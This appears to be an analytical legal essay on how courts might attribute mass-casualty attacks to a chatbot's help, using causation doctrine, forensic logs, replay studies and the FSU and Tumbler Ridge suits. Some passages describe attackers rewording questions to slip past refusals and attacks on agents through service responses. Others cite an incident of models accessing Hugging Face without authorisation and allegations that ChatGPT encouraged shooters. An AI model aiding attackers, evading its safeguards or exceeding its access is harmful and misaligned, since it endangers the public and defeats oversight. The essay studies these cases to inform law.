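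Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence is probabilistic. Courts accept eyewitnesses, and relying on a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time would lead to as many mistakes as relying on the market share. Refusing to use statistics also does harm, because the people whom the large company did hit would get nothing. Kozinski gives an example where hardly anyone would object to statistical evidence. If 50 people who ate at the same restaurant get food poisoning that night, it is reasonable to blame the food even if no dish is left to test. The risk ratio is enormous because so few of them would otherwise have fallen ill that night.

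The argument for relying on statistics is strongest when better evidence cannot exist. Scientists could not reconstruct how a drug might have damaged a developing limb, so the Bendectin claimants had little else to offer. An attacker who takes advice from a chatbot may leave a record of the question, the answer and what happened next. If such a record exists and the families do not produce it, a jury has good reason to be suspicious of a case built on an uplift trial. If the attacker destroyed the record, the families are in much the same position as the Bendectin claimants, and it seems harsh to reject the only evidence they could have.

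US courts have often treated a risk ratio of 2 as a minimum since the 1995 decision. In 2004 a federal court in California, hearing claims over silicone breast implants, said that a ratio above 2 was needed to draw conclusions about one person from a study of a population. In 2009, in a case about medical treatment, the Fifth Circuit held that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk. The UK Supreme Court has been more generous to claimants in one kind of case. Luo and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), in which the court held an employer fully responsible for a mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, because the employer had materially increased the risk. The ratio was about 1.18, which corresponds to a 15 per cent probability that the employer caused the cancer.

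The threshold has critics in the United States too. *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes an objection, found in both the judges' handbook and the Restatement of Torts, that the ratio misleads when an exposure makes a disease start sooner. If a model let every successful attacker finish a month earlier but helped no one else succeed, the ratio over a whole year could still be 1, the same as if the model had no effect. The article replies that researchers can calculate separate ratios for shorter periods. That would reveal the effect in a trial that recorded when each person finished, as Hong and colleagues' did, but a court would still have to decide whether an earlier attack is a harm for which the developer should pay.

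The more immediate danger for the families is that a judge excludes the trial's results before the jury hears them. The Ninth Circuit held that studies with ratios below 2 would only confuse a jury if the claimants offered them as proof of causation. But another footnote allows claimants to combine such a study with other evidence. For example, a woman who smokes but does not drink might show that smoking more than doubles the risk for non-drinkers, even if the ratio for all smokers is 1.5. A trial with a ratio of 1.4 might therefore reach the jury if the families also had the attacker's notes, but probably not without them.

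## Records and forensic evidence of what the model did

Notes could raise the families' case above 50 per cent only if they exist and somebody finds them. The table lists the main records that an investigator would look for in the running example. It is easier to prove that the attacker used the hosted model than to establish what the attacker would have done without it, because fewer records help with the second question.

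| Record | Evidence of use | Evidence of what would have happened without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the attacker asked and what the model answered | Little, unless the attacker described their results to the model |
| Refusals | The attacker sought help that the developer meant to withhold | What the attacker did when that help was missing |
| Account identity | Who was probably typing | None |
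| Search history and downloads | Which other sources the attacker consulted | Whether the attacker already had the answer, or was close to finding it |
| Failed attempts before first using the model | None | What the attacker could do unaided |
| Dates of progress | Whether an answer came before a success | Whether progress sped up after the answer |

Prosecutors already rely on chat logs, mostly to prove what a suspect was thinking. *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes murder and arson cases, and inquiries into shootings, in which the logs helped show mindset and motive. The logs are much weaker evidence that a suspect needed the model's help. According to NBC Los Angeles, the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he might have found the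 same information with a search engine.

A log can also leave a user's intent unclear. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI banned users who had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. People familiar with such requests to several companies' chatbots could not tell whether the requests were part of real plots or tests of what the chatbots would do.

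Refusals are valuable evidence because they come close to a natural experiment in which the attacker has to manage without the hosted model for a while. The developer has good evidence for its replaceability defence if the attacker got the answer from the open-weight model within the hour. But if the project stalled for three weeks and resumed only when a reworded question got through, that is good evidence for the families against the defence. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker who expects a rewording to work has less reason to look elsewhere than one with no access to the model.

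An attacker's failed attempts before using the model have an advantage over any experimental trial because they involve the attacker rather than other people. But people improve with practice, so an attacker who failed four times might have succeeded on the fifth attempt without the model. Investigators would want to know what the attacker changed before the fifth attempt and whether the model had recommended that change.

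Dates can also mislead. Suppose the attacker consulted the model on 60 of the project's 120 days. A breakthrough that had nothing to do with the model would still have a 50 per cent chance of falling on one of those days. A breakthrough on one of those days is therefore at most twice as likely if the model made the difference as if it did not. Doubling the odds implied by the laboratory trial's 29 per cent gives a probability of only 45 per cent that it did. If the attacker had asked about the difficult step just once in three weeks and solved it the next day, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

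Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone cannot distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They examined 24,000 test runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. About 85 per cent of the successful attacks on the agents came through the responses of online services. This does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks delivered that way, because about 85 per cent of the tasks they could classify used the same route.

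### Where the evidence goes missing

If the attacker wiped the machine that ran the open-weight model, a jury might see four months of conversations with the hosted model and none with the open-weight one, and conclude that all the help came from the hosted model. But the loss could also help the hosted model's developer, which can suggest that the missing conversations contained the same answers. The families have more to lose from the missing evidence because they bear the burden of proof.

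Attackers may also delete their conversations with a hosted model. James Gates, who alleges that his wife tried to poison him with ChatGPT's help, says he found a note in her handwriting with the reminders "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT", according to Hindustan Times. His complaint still includes screenshots that he says show parts of her conversations with ChatGPT. Police can sometimes find such material on a suspect's own devices. The Justice Department's *New Albany man pleads guilty* describes how they did so in the case of a man who threatened public officials.

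A court can order a developer to stop deleting logs, but the order comes too late for any logs already deleted. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) reports that in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to preserve output data "that would otherwise be deleted".

The conversation the user saw may also be an incomplete record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The data on the chips running the model disappears first, often within a single request. The full text the model received, including the developer's hidden instructions and any retrieved documents, is next, and it is usually lost unless someone logged it. The model's parameters and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer. The hidden instructions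 could matter a great deal to the families because they may help show which safeguards were operating when the attacker got an answer.

Developers also update and retire their models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an outside investigator may test a different model from the one that caused the harm and be unable to tell. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact model version and settings that produced it. Without this link, a developer who shows that its current model refuses the attacker's questions has proved little about the version the attacker used.

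If the attacker is dead, nobody can ask what they would have done next. This may matter less than it seems, because an attacker facing trial would have reason to blame the chatbot.

Some of the evidence may also be unsuitable for open court, especially the answers that helped the attacker most. A court can seal those answers and show them only to vetted experts, but jurors would then have to rely on those experts to judge how useful the answers were. In a US civil case, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If that evidence was about training the attacker received abroad, the developer might lose its best proof that the attacker didn't need the model.

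### The anthrax letters of 2001

Attribution can remain uncertain even when investigators have the weapon. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case and conducted more than 10,000 witness interviews. Twenty-nine laboratories helped analyse the evidence. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 after an overdose.

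At the FBI's request, a committee of scientists reviewed the laboratory work. Its report, the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The FBI had correctly identified the strain and, by comparing genetic mutations, had linked the spores to a flask at Ivins's laboratory. The committee found that the results were consistent with that origin but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another sample. It thought the Justice Department had overstated the link. It did not review the rest of the criminal investigation and took no view on Ivins's guilt.

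The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker had needed or how long the work had taken, which might have been anything from a few days to several months. If the same were true of the weapon in the running example, a court could not tell from its quality whether a biology graduate could have made it unaided. To prove uplift, the families would have to rely on notes, logs and witnesses.

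Secrecy also limited the review. The committee was already at the end of its study when it received some information about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The evidence from those samples was inconsistent, and the committee said the full data, including the classified documents, deserved a more thorough review.

A civil case then cast doubt on the official account. The family of Robert Stevens, the first victim to die, sued the government for $50 million, alleging that the Army laboratory had been negligent. In July 2011, the Justice Department lawyers defending the suit told the court that Ivins's secure work area lacked the specialised equipment he would have needed to make the powder, although the FBI had said he made it at that laboratory. Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg (2011), in *Justice Department Retracts Statements on Anthrax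 Lab*, attribute the contradiction to the department's need to support the FBI's case against Ivins while limiting the government's liability for his employer.

The department retracted the statement within days. PBS's *Judge Allows Feds to Revise Filing in Anthrax Case* reports that the judge let the department correct 10 errors, accepting a government lawyer's explanation that the FBI and prosecutors had pointed them out only after the filing. The correction did not affect the sworn testimony of laboratory scientists who doubted that Ivins could have made the powder there. According to PBS's *New Documents Cast Doubt on Federal Anthrax Case*, investigators had charted a sharp rise in the hours Ivins spent in the secure laboratories before the letters went out. The chart is evidence that he had the opportunity, but it does not show that he could have made the powder there.

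The government settled the suit for $2.5 million (PBS, *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 Million*). Ivins died when prosecutors were close to seeking an indictment, so the evidence was never tested in a criminal trial either.

An AI case would have one advantage, because a chatbot conversation can leave a dated record of the exact exchange. But it would also add a second attribution problem, because the court would have to determine who carried out the attack and how before it could consider what the model had contributed.

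### Replaying the incident

Researchers who study failures of AI agents have a more direct way to test a counterfactual: they return the system to an earlier point, change one thing, and run it forward again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this many times for each step, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. Shah tested the method on small artificial systems with built-in causes of failure. In one, failure required two steps to go wrong together. The method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant third step about 0, and the scores added up to almost exactly the correct total. This is a useful check of the mathematics, but in a real incident investigators have no known causes to compare the scores against.

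Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, went further with a system that combines replay with tamper-evident records. They tested it on teams of language models solving school-level maths problems and on simulated robot accidents based on public safety reports. On the maths problems, its error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that only read the transcript. On the simulated accidents, where its causal test is equivalent to the NESS test, it found the planted causes exactly. Language models that only read the transcript blamed someone every time when the accident was nobody's fault, even though the instructions offered "none" as an answer. A court should therefore be wary of an expert who feeds four months of conversations to a language model and asks it whether the chatbot was responsible.

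Audita had no such advantage on recorded failures that Du and Chen could not rerun. It also cannot detect influence from sources outside the record, which in the running example would include the published papers and anything the attacker asked the open-weight model.

A replay can be wrong even when repeated replays agree. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at one setting and 20 at another. The saved files left out the position of a random number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. The test did not involve a language model, and the final score never changed, so it does not show how often replays would mislead a court. But it shows that an expert has to compare a replay with the original events as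 well as with other replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that no measured rate of agreement of the kind they think necessary had been reported for any of the replay methods they examined.

A hosted model's answers are harder to reproduce than an open-weight model's. Shah notes that a hosted model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the computation depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A local model with a fixed random seed, run one request at a time, gives the same answer every time. In the running example, investigators may not know what the attacker asked the open-weight model, though they could reproduce its answers exactly if they did. They know what the attacker asked the hosted model but can only estimate how it tends to answer.

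A bigger obstacle is that replay works by rerunning every later step, and in a weapons attack a person takes most of those steps. Software can't rerun the attacker's decision to keep going or their laboratory work, so it would be a mistake to present the replay's output as the probability that the attack would have failed.

Replay could still settle two narrower matters. An expert could run the attacker's saved questions through the open-weight model and see how often it gave an equally good answer, which tests the first premise of the replaceability defence. The expert could also run them through the original hosted model with better safeguards, which is close to the comparison that negligence law requires. If the safeguarded version refused a crucial question 95 times in 100, an attacker who tried 20 times would still have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰),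 assuming independent attempts. But a careful developer might have suspended the account long before the twentieth attempt, so the expert would need to test the whole system of safeguards and not just one reply.

### Better records and the privacy objection

The 2026 process model by Dehghantanha and Homayoun divides the investigation of an AI incident into four phases, from collecting evidence to reporting on it. An investigator's conclusions depend on what they can examine. A developer can examine the AI's parameters and training data, a business that uses the AI can examine its own logs, and an outside regulator may have only questions put to the AI and its answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's main practical advice is to establish this access first, collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, and state how confident each finding is. They illustrate the process model with an invented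 case of a financial assistant, and call the process model "a first scaffold, not a validated standard".

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose building the record before anything goes wrong. Their design, which nobody has yet tested, places recorders outside the AI system's control and numbers the entries so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. It also limits what investigators may claim. With a sealed log alone, they could only describe events. They would also need replay to claim causation, and confirmation from independent records to name a responsible party. For closed models that change without notice, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim if replay could not give a meaningful estimate. This is stricter than the civil standard, under which a jury could find for the families based on one company's logs and the attacker's notebook.

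A duty to keep logs would be simpler. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, and Sardianos and colleagues give six months as the minimum retention period. But a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk under the Act merely because someone could misuse it. Six months would also be too short. If the developer deleted each conversation after six months, and the police identified the attacker three months after the attack, any conversations from more than three months before the attack would be gone. Those early conversations could be the best evidence of what the attacker could not yet do. In the anthrax case, prosecutors were preparing to indict Ivins almost seven years after the letters.

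The objection to keeping everything for years is that nearly all of it concerns innocent people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, according to Malkin, and many of them discuss their health, marriages and legal troubles with it. Levenson reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the lack of legal protection for these conversations a "huge issue", because a court can make the company hand over conversations that would be protected if the user had had them with a lawyer or doctor. A judge has already ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations in the New York Times case, a copyright dispute that had nothing to do with wrongdoing by the users.

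Sardianos and colleagues offer a partial reply. A company could deter tampering by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of its logs, which reveal nothing about the contents but let a court check later whether anyone has altered the logs. The company would keep the fingerprints for years, but to protect privacy it would keep the conversations for a shorter time and disclose them only under legal process. A fingerprint cannot restore a deleted conversation, so it would help the families only if a copy survived.

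A better compromise would be to keep only the conversations that a developer's filters flag as possible weapons work, store them for several years with the model version and hidden instructions, and require a court order for access. Most of the people whose conversations were kept would still be innocent, and the archive would be dangerous if stolen. The filters would also miss some attackers, perhaps including those the safeguards failed to stop. But this would intrude on privacy far less than a general duty to keep records, and developers that ban users over such requests already examine some of these conversations.

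The developer has the best access for an investigation but a financial interest in the result, and the 2011 anthrax filing shows that a government department can have conflicting interests too. An independent body with the power to demand logs and old model versions would avoid much of this problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation crashes to prevent more of them, is a precedent. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of damages suits, although litigants can use its investigators' factual reports. The same rule would work well for AI incidents, because developers would have less reason to resist an inquiry whose conclusions could not be used in a damages suit, and the families would still get the dates, the conversations and the results of any replay.

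## The attacker's crime and the developer's fault

Even if the conversations and the attacker's notes persuade a jury that the attack would have failed without the hosted model, the families could still lose for either of two reasons. The court may treat the attacker's crime as a superseding cause, a later event so independent of the developer's carelessness that it ends the developer's responsibility. Or the jury may find that the attack depended on the model but not on anything the developer did wrong. The claim would then fail for lack of tortious-aspect causation, the requirement that the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm. The test that New York dropped from its RAISE Act contained versions of both obstacles, since liability depended on whether the attacker's act was foreseeable and whether reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm.

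### When a crime breaks the causal chain

Courts once treated a deliberate crime almost automatically as the end of the causal chain. Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, explained that this seems natural because people tend to trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed act and stop there. On this view, the person who released the weapon caused the 120 deaths, and the developer only provided an opportunity.

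The rule has a large exception, because some precautions exist only to stop other people's wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable despite the thief's intervention, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

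Section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts likewise provides that if the likelihood of someone else's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. Section 34 of the Third Restatement more simply limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

The exception seems to fit the running example. Safeguards against weapons requests exist only to stop people who would misuse the answers, so a developer that carelessly left them out could not easily use the misuse as an excuse. Its better argument would be that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal. US law does not ordinarily require anyone to control a third party or protect others from them without a special relationship, such as that between a jailer and a prisoner. The developer could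 also argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack. Courts have accepted both arguments from fertiliser makers.

### Fertiliser and anthrax

Three American decisions concern dangerous materials that someone used to attack the public. None of the suits went to trial, so the courts assumed that the claimants' factual allegations were true.

| Case | Alleged facts | Holding |
|---|---|---|
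| *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (Tenth Circuit, 1998) | A manufacturer sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as fertiliser. Bombers bought it from a farm cooperative and destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people. | The bombing was a superseding cause, so the suit failed |
| *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (Third Circuit, 1999) | Manufacturers sold fertiliser products without additives that would have made them harder to detonate. Bombers used the products at the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people. | The manufacturers owed no duty, and the bombing broke the causal chain, so the suit failed |
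| *United States v. Stevens* (Florida Supreme Court, 2008) | An Army laboratory guarded its anthrax carelessly although samples had gone missing. Someone posted anthrax from it in 2001, killing Robert Stevens. | A laboratory owes the public reasonable care to prevent the theft and misuse of such materials |

In *Gaines-Tabb*, the Tenth Circuit reasoned that a fertiliser company did not have to anticipate people who could build a working fertiliser bomb, because so few had the necessary ingredients and skills. This reasoning would be harder for an AI developer to rely on, because a model that provides substantial uplift increases the number of people who can carry out an attack.

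Righetti's estimates imply that almost none of these people would try, and a developer could cite this in its defence. The number of likely attackers is a poor test of what a company should guard against, though, because it ignores how many people each of them could kill.

In *Arcadian*, the Third Circuit emphasised that the products were safe when farmers used them as intended. The bombers had to combine and alter them to make a bomb, and the court thought earlier fertiliser bombings too isolated to make this one foreseeable. Judging foreseeability by past attacks is hard on the victims of the first attack of a new kind, who have no earlier one to cite. This approach should offer less protection to developers that test their models for weapons assistance, because they look for this kind of misuse before it has ever caused a disaster.

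The government argued in *Stevens* that it had no duty to control a third party's crime. The Florida court answered that this rule protects people who merely fail to help, whereas the laboratory had created the danger by working with anthrax. Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk", and the widow alleged that samples had been missing since 1992. The court decided only that the duty existed, leaving breach and causation open. The government settled before any court ruled on whether the crime was a superseding cause.

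The cases differ partly because *Gaines-Tabb* was decided on causation and *Stevens* on duty, under the laws of different states. But the facts also made *Stevens* an easier case for the victim. Anthrax spores are already dangerous, unlike fertiliser, which someone has to make into a bomb. Guarding a laboratory inconveniences a few scientists, but changing the formula of fertiliser affects every farmer who buys it. The laboratory also still had the anthrax when it could have prevented the theft, while the manufacturer no longer had the fertiliser when the bombers bought it.

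A hosted model has something in common with both. Like fertiliser, it has an enormous number of innocent users, and its answers are harmless until somebody does a lot of work with them. But the developer keeps control of the model, because the developer's servers process every question. The developer can therefore refuse a request or close an account without withdrawing the service from everyone else, though the false alarms from Anthropic's filters show that this still affects some innocent users.

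Control seems the most important of these features, because it determines what the defendant could have done to prevent the harm. *Stevens* is therefore probably the better guide for dangerous requests about weapons made to a hosted model. *Gaines-Tabb* is a better guide for ordinary scientific explanations, which nobody would think of restricting. Once released, an open-weight model is also closer to fertiliser, although its developer could have kept control by not releasing it.

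The developer could object that the anthrax killer took something without permission, whereas the attacker in the running example was a customer using the service on offer. This objection is weaker if the attacker disguised the questions to get past the safeguards, because that looks more like theft. If the model answered plain questions about a weapon, the comparison with an ordinary sale is stronger, but the families also have better evidence that the developer was careless.

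### The breach has to have made the difference

The Massachusetts case *Ford v. Trident Fisheries* (1919) illustrates the second hurdle. The mate of a fishing trawler fell overboard and disappeared. His family complained that the crew had lashed the rescue boat to the deck instead of hanging it ready to launch. The court found no evidence that a properly stowed boat would have saved him. He would not have drowned if the trawler had stayed in port, but his family did not claim that going to sea was wrongful.

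The families in the running example similarly need two things to be true. The attack must have depended on the hosted model's help, and reasonable safeguards must have been able to keep that help from the attacker. Let *m* be the probability of the first and *s* the probability of the second, given the first. Then

probability that the breach made the difference = *m* × *s*.

Evidence from the attacker's notes raised *m*, the probability that the model made the difference, to 67 per cent in an earlier calculation. That is above the civil standard of 50 per cent, but the families must also prove that the breach made the difference. The probability of that is *m* times *s*, the probability that reasonable safeguards would have worked, so *s* must be above about 75 per cent. If *s* were 70 per cent, the product would be only 47 per cent, and the families would lose despite having shown that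 the model probably made the difference.

In the earlier replay example, with a 95 per cent refusal rate and 20 attempts, *s*, the chance that the attacker never gets an answer, is only 36 per cent. The product is then 24 per cent, and the families lose. If a careful developer would have suspended the account after the fifth attempt, *s* rises to 77 per cent and the product to 52 per cent, so the families win. If the suspension would have come after the sixth attempt, the product is 49 per cent and they lose.

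These figures are too close to the threshold to decide a case. But they show that the families should challenge the developer's whole system of safeguards, including its account monitoring, because a high refusal rate may not stop a patient attacker. The table compares ways to describe the developer's breach.

| Alleged breach | What a careful developer would have done | What the families must show about causation |
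|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | Refused the crucial questions | The attacker would not have got past the refusals |
| Too little testing | Found the dangerous ability and added safeguards | A reasonable test would have revealed it, and the safeguards would have held |
| Poor monitoring | Suspended the account early | The attacker would not have returned under another name or succeeded elsewhere |
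| No warning to the police | Reported the attacker | The police would have acted in time |
| Releasing the model at all | Kept it from the public | The attack would have failed without the model |

The last option makes causation easiest to prove, because *s* becomes 100 per cent. But it makes breach hardest to prove, because a court would have to find that releasing the model was unreasonable despite its benefits to other users. Ramakrishnan counts negligence law's sensitivity to such benefits as one of its advantages for governing AI. With a narrower complaint, claimants can prove carelessness more easily but will find it harder to connect that carelessness with the deaths.

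### The suits over the Florida State University shooting

The pending cases that come closest to testing these two hurdles involve guns. They are an imperfect guide to a case about a weapon such as a biological one, because shooting people requires far less specialist knowledge than making a biological weapon, so a chatbot has less room to help. Courts have so far ruled only on procedure. The table covers the rulings reported up to 4 December 2026, along with one in a murder-suicide case.

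| Proceeding | Main allegation | Rulings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State University suits, in federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped and encouraged the gunman | None on OpenAI's motions to dismiss |
| Florida's civil suit | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety | A federal judge returned it to a state court; none on the state's request for an injunction |
| Florida's criminal investigation | Possible aiding and abetting | None, and no reported charges |
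| Tumbler Ridge suits, in federal court in California | OpenAI failed to warn the police about the killer | None on the motions to dismiss; a hearing on where to try the cases set for 17 December |
| Murder-suicide suit, in federal court in California | ChatGPT brought about two deaths | A judge refused to pause it while a state case continued |

According to the Daily Journal, Judge Seeborg observed in the murder-suicide case that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The same reasoning could limit how much the gun suits help families in a weapons case. Proof that a developer knew its chatbot might encourage a shooting would not show that it knew the chatbot could help with a biological weapon.

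Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, filed her suit in May 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial that October. The complaint alleges that he sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it advised him on his weapons and on when the campus was busy, and "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. According to CNA (2026), he also allegedly discussed mass shootings and the lethality of his weapons with the chatbot.

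OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT gave only public information and denies that it encouraged harm. The company also said that after the shooting it found an account it believed to be his and shared it with the police.

The claim that ChatGPT supplied useful facts has a causation problem. According to the complaint itself, as reported in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), Ikner got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. He was also a student at the university, so he could have seen for himself when the campus was busy. If ChatGPT had refused to answer those questions, very little might have changed.

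The allegation of encouragement would help the claimants more if they could prove it. A superseding cause must be independent of the defendant's conduct, and a shooting that the chatbot helped inspire would not be. The counterfactual question would also change to whether Ikner would have wanted to attack anyone without the chatbot's encouragement, and access to public information has little bearing on that. But it is hard to prove what someone's state of mind would otherwise have been, and thousands of messages could show that he was already disturbed as easily as that ChatGPT made him worse.

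Joshi's third theory is that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots", or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise the threat. The failure made a difference only if a better system would have noticed the pattern and someone would then have stopped the attacker. OpenAI says it alerts the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk. A jury would have to decide whether these conversations met that standard, and whether a reasonable company would have used a lower one.

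Other suits have followed, including one filed in August by a survivor, Reese Gourley (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Field reports that OpenAI, in its October motion against three of the suits, argued that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If ChatGPT is not a product, the claimants cannot use product liability law, which lets them attack a defective design directly.

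An earlier ruling by a federal judge in Florida is unhelpful to OpenAI on this point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Ramakrishnan lists among the first decisions about suits over such models, a mother blamed a chatbot app for her teenage son's suicide. The judge allowed her product liability claims to continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Judges in other districts do not have to follow the ruling, and the case did not involve an attack on anyone else.

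OpenAI also relies on free speech in the Florida State University litigation. Joshi has replied that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. First Amendment protection has limits even for a book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a published murder manual, and the Fourth Circuit allowed the victims' relatives to sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the manual. OpenAI has made no such concession, and a court is much less likely to find that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot had that knowledge and intent.

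The claimants have since amended their complaints. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too. If the judge agrees, the reason will matter a great deal for weapons cases. A ruling that OpenAI had no duty could protect developers generally, whereas a ruling that ChatGPT's help was too trivial to have made a difference would depend on the facts of this case.

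### Florida's own actions against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced the criminal investigation after prosecutors read the conversations between Ikner and ChatGPT. To convict someone of aiding a crime, prosecutors usually have to prove that the person intended to help it happen. Intent is harder to prove than foreseeability, and proving it would be difficult if nobody at OpenAI knew of the plan. In September, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reported that Uthmeier wanted new legislation to punish companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Such legislation would be less necessary if a prosecution were straightforward, though the proposal doesn't show that current law is inadequate.

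Florida filed a separate civil suit in June 2026, becoming the first state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable without warning users that it could be dangerous, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). To win on this claim, the state probably does not need to prove that ChatGPT caused the shooting, because misleading consumers about a product can be unlawful even if no one dies. In September, a judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether the claims were true, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

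Uthmeier then asked a Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, including a third-party safety review, and to keep children off ChatGPT. His motion cites other incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models accessed the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation.

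An injunction on these terms would be a kind of assessment duty imposed by a judge. The state would not have to prove what a chatbot contributed to a past attack, because it would be arguing about the danger of future models. But a trial judge in one county is not well placed to design or supervise a programme of safety reviews. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have at least specified what developers must assess and who enforces the duty.

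### Tumbler Ridge and the warning that OpenAI did not give

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI does not dispute these facts, and Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

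The claimants also allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the company's safety team recommended telling the police, and that its leaders vetoed the recommendation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls part of this account false, in particular the claim that its chief global affairs officer was involved in the decision. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for a report.

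There were seven suits in April and 41 by November, including one by the province and the local school district. The province also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the killer's violent ideas. Its complaint, described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026), criticises OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. The province says that the guidelines told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and that OpenAI added a firm rule against assisting violence only in December 2025.

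If OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, it would be hard to call the shooting a superseding cause, since the warning would have been meant to prevent a shooting. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. One claimant has argued that OpenAI had a similar duty to protect others. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

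That reply is correct but does not settle the matter. The duty in *Tarasoff* arose from the therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient, and courts could extend it to a company that has reviewed a user's conversations and banned the user over them. There are good arguments against doing so. A therapist knows a patient well, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from strangers, many of whom are writing fiction or exaggerating. A company that feared liability might also report far too many people to the police.

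*Stevens* imposed a duty on the laboratory because it had created the risk. The province could also argue for a duty on that basis, because ChatGPT allegedly reinforced violent ideas and made an already dangerous person more dangerous. But OpenAI says that daily use fell from an average of about 30 messages between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The lower use makes it less likely that ChatGPT drove the attack in the final months before it, but doesn't affect the claim about June 2025, when OpenAI allegedly had its best chance to warn someone.

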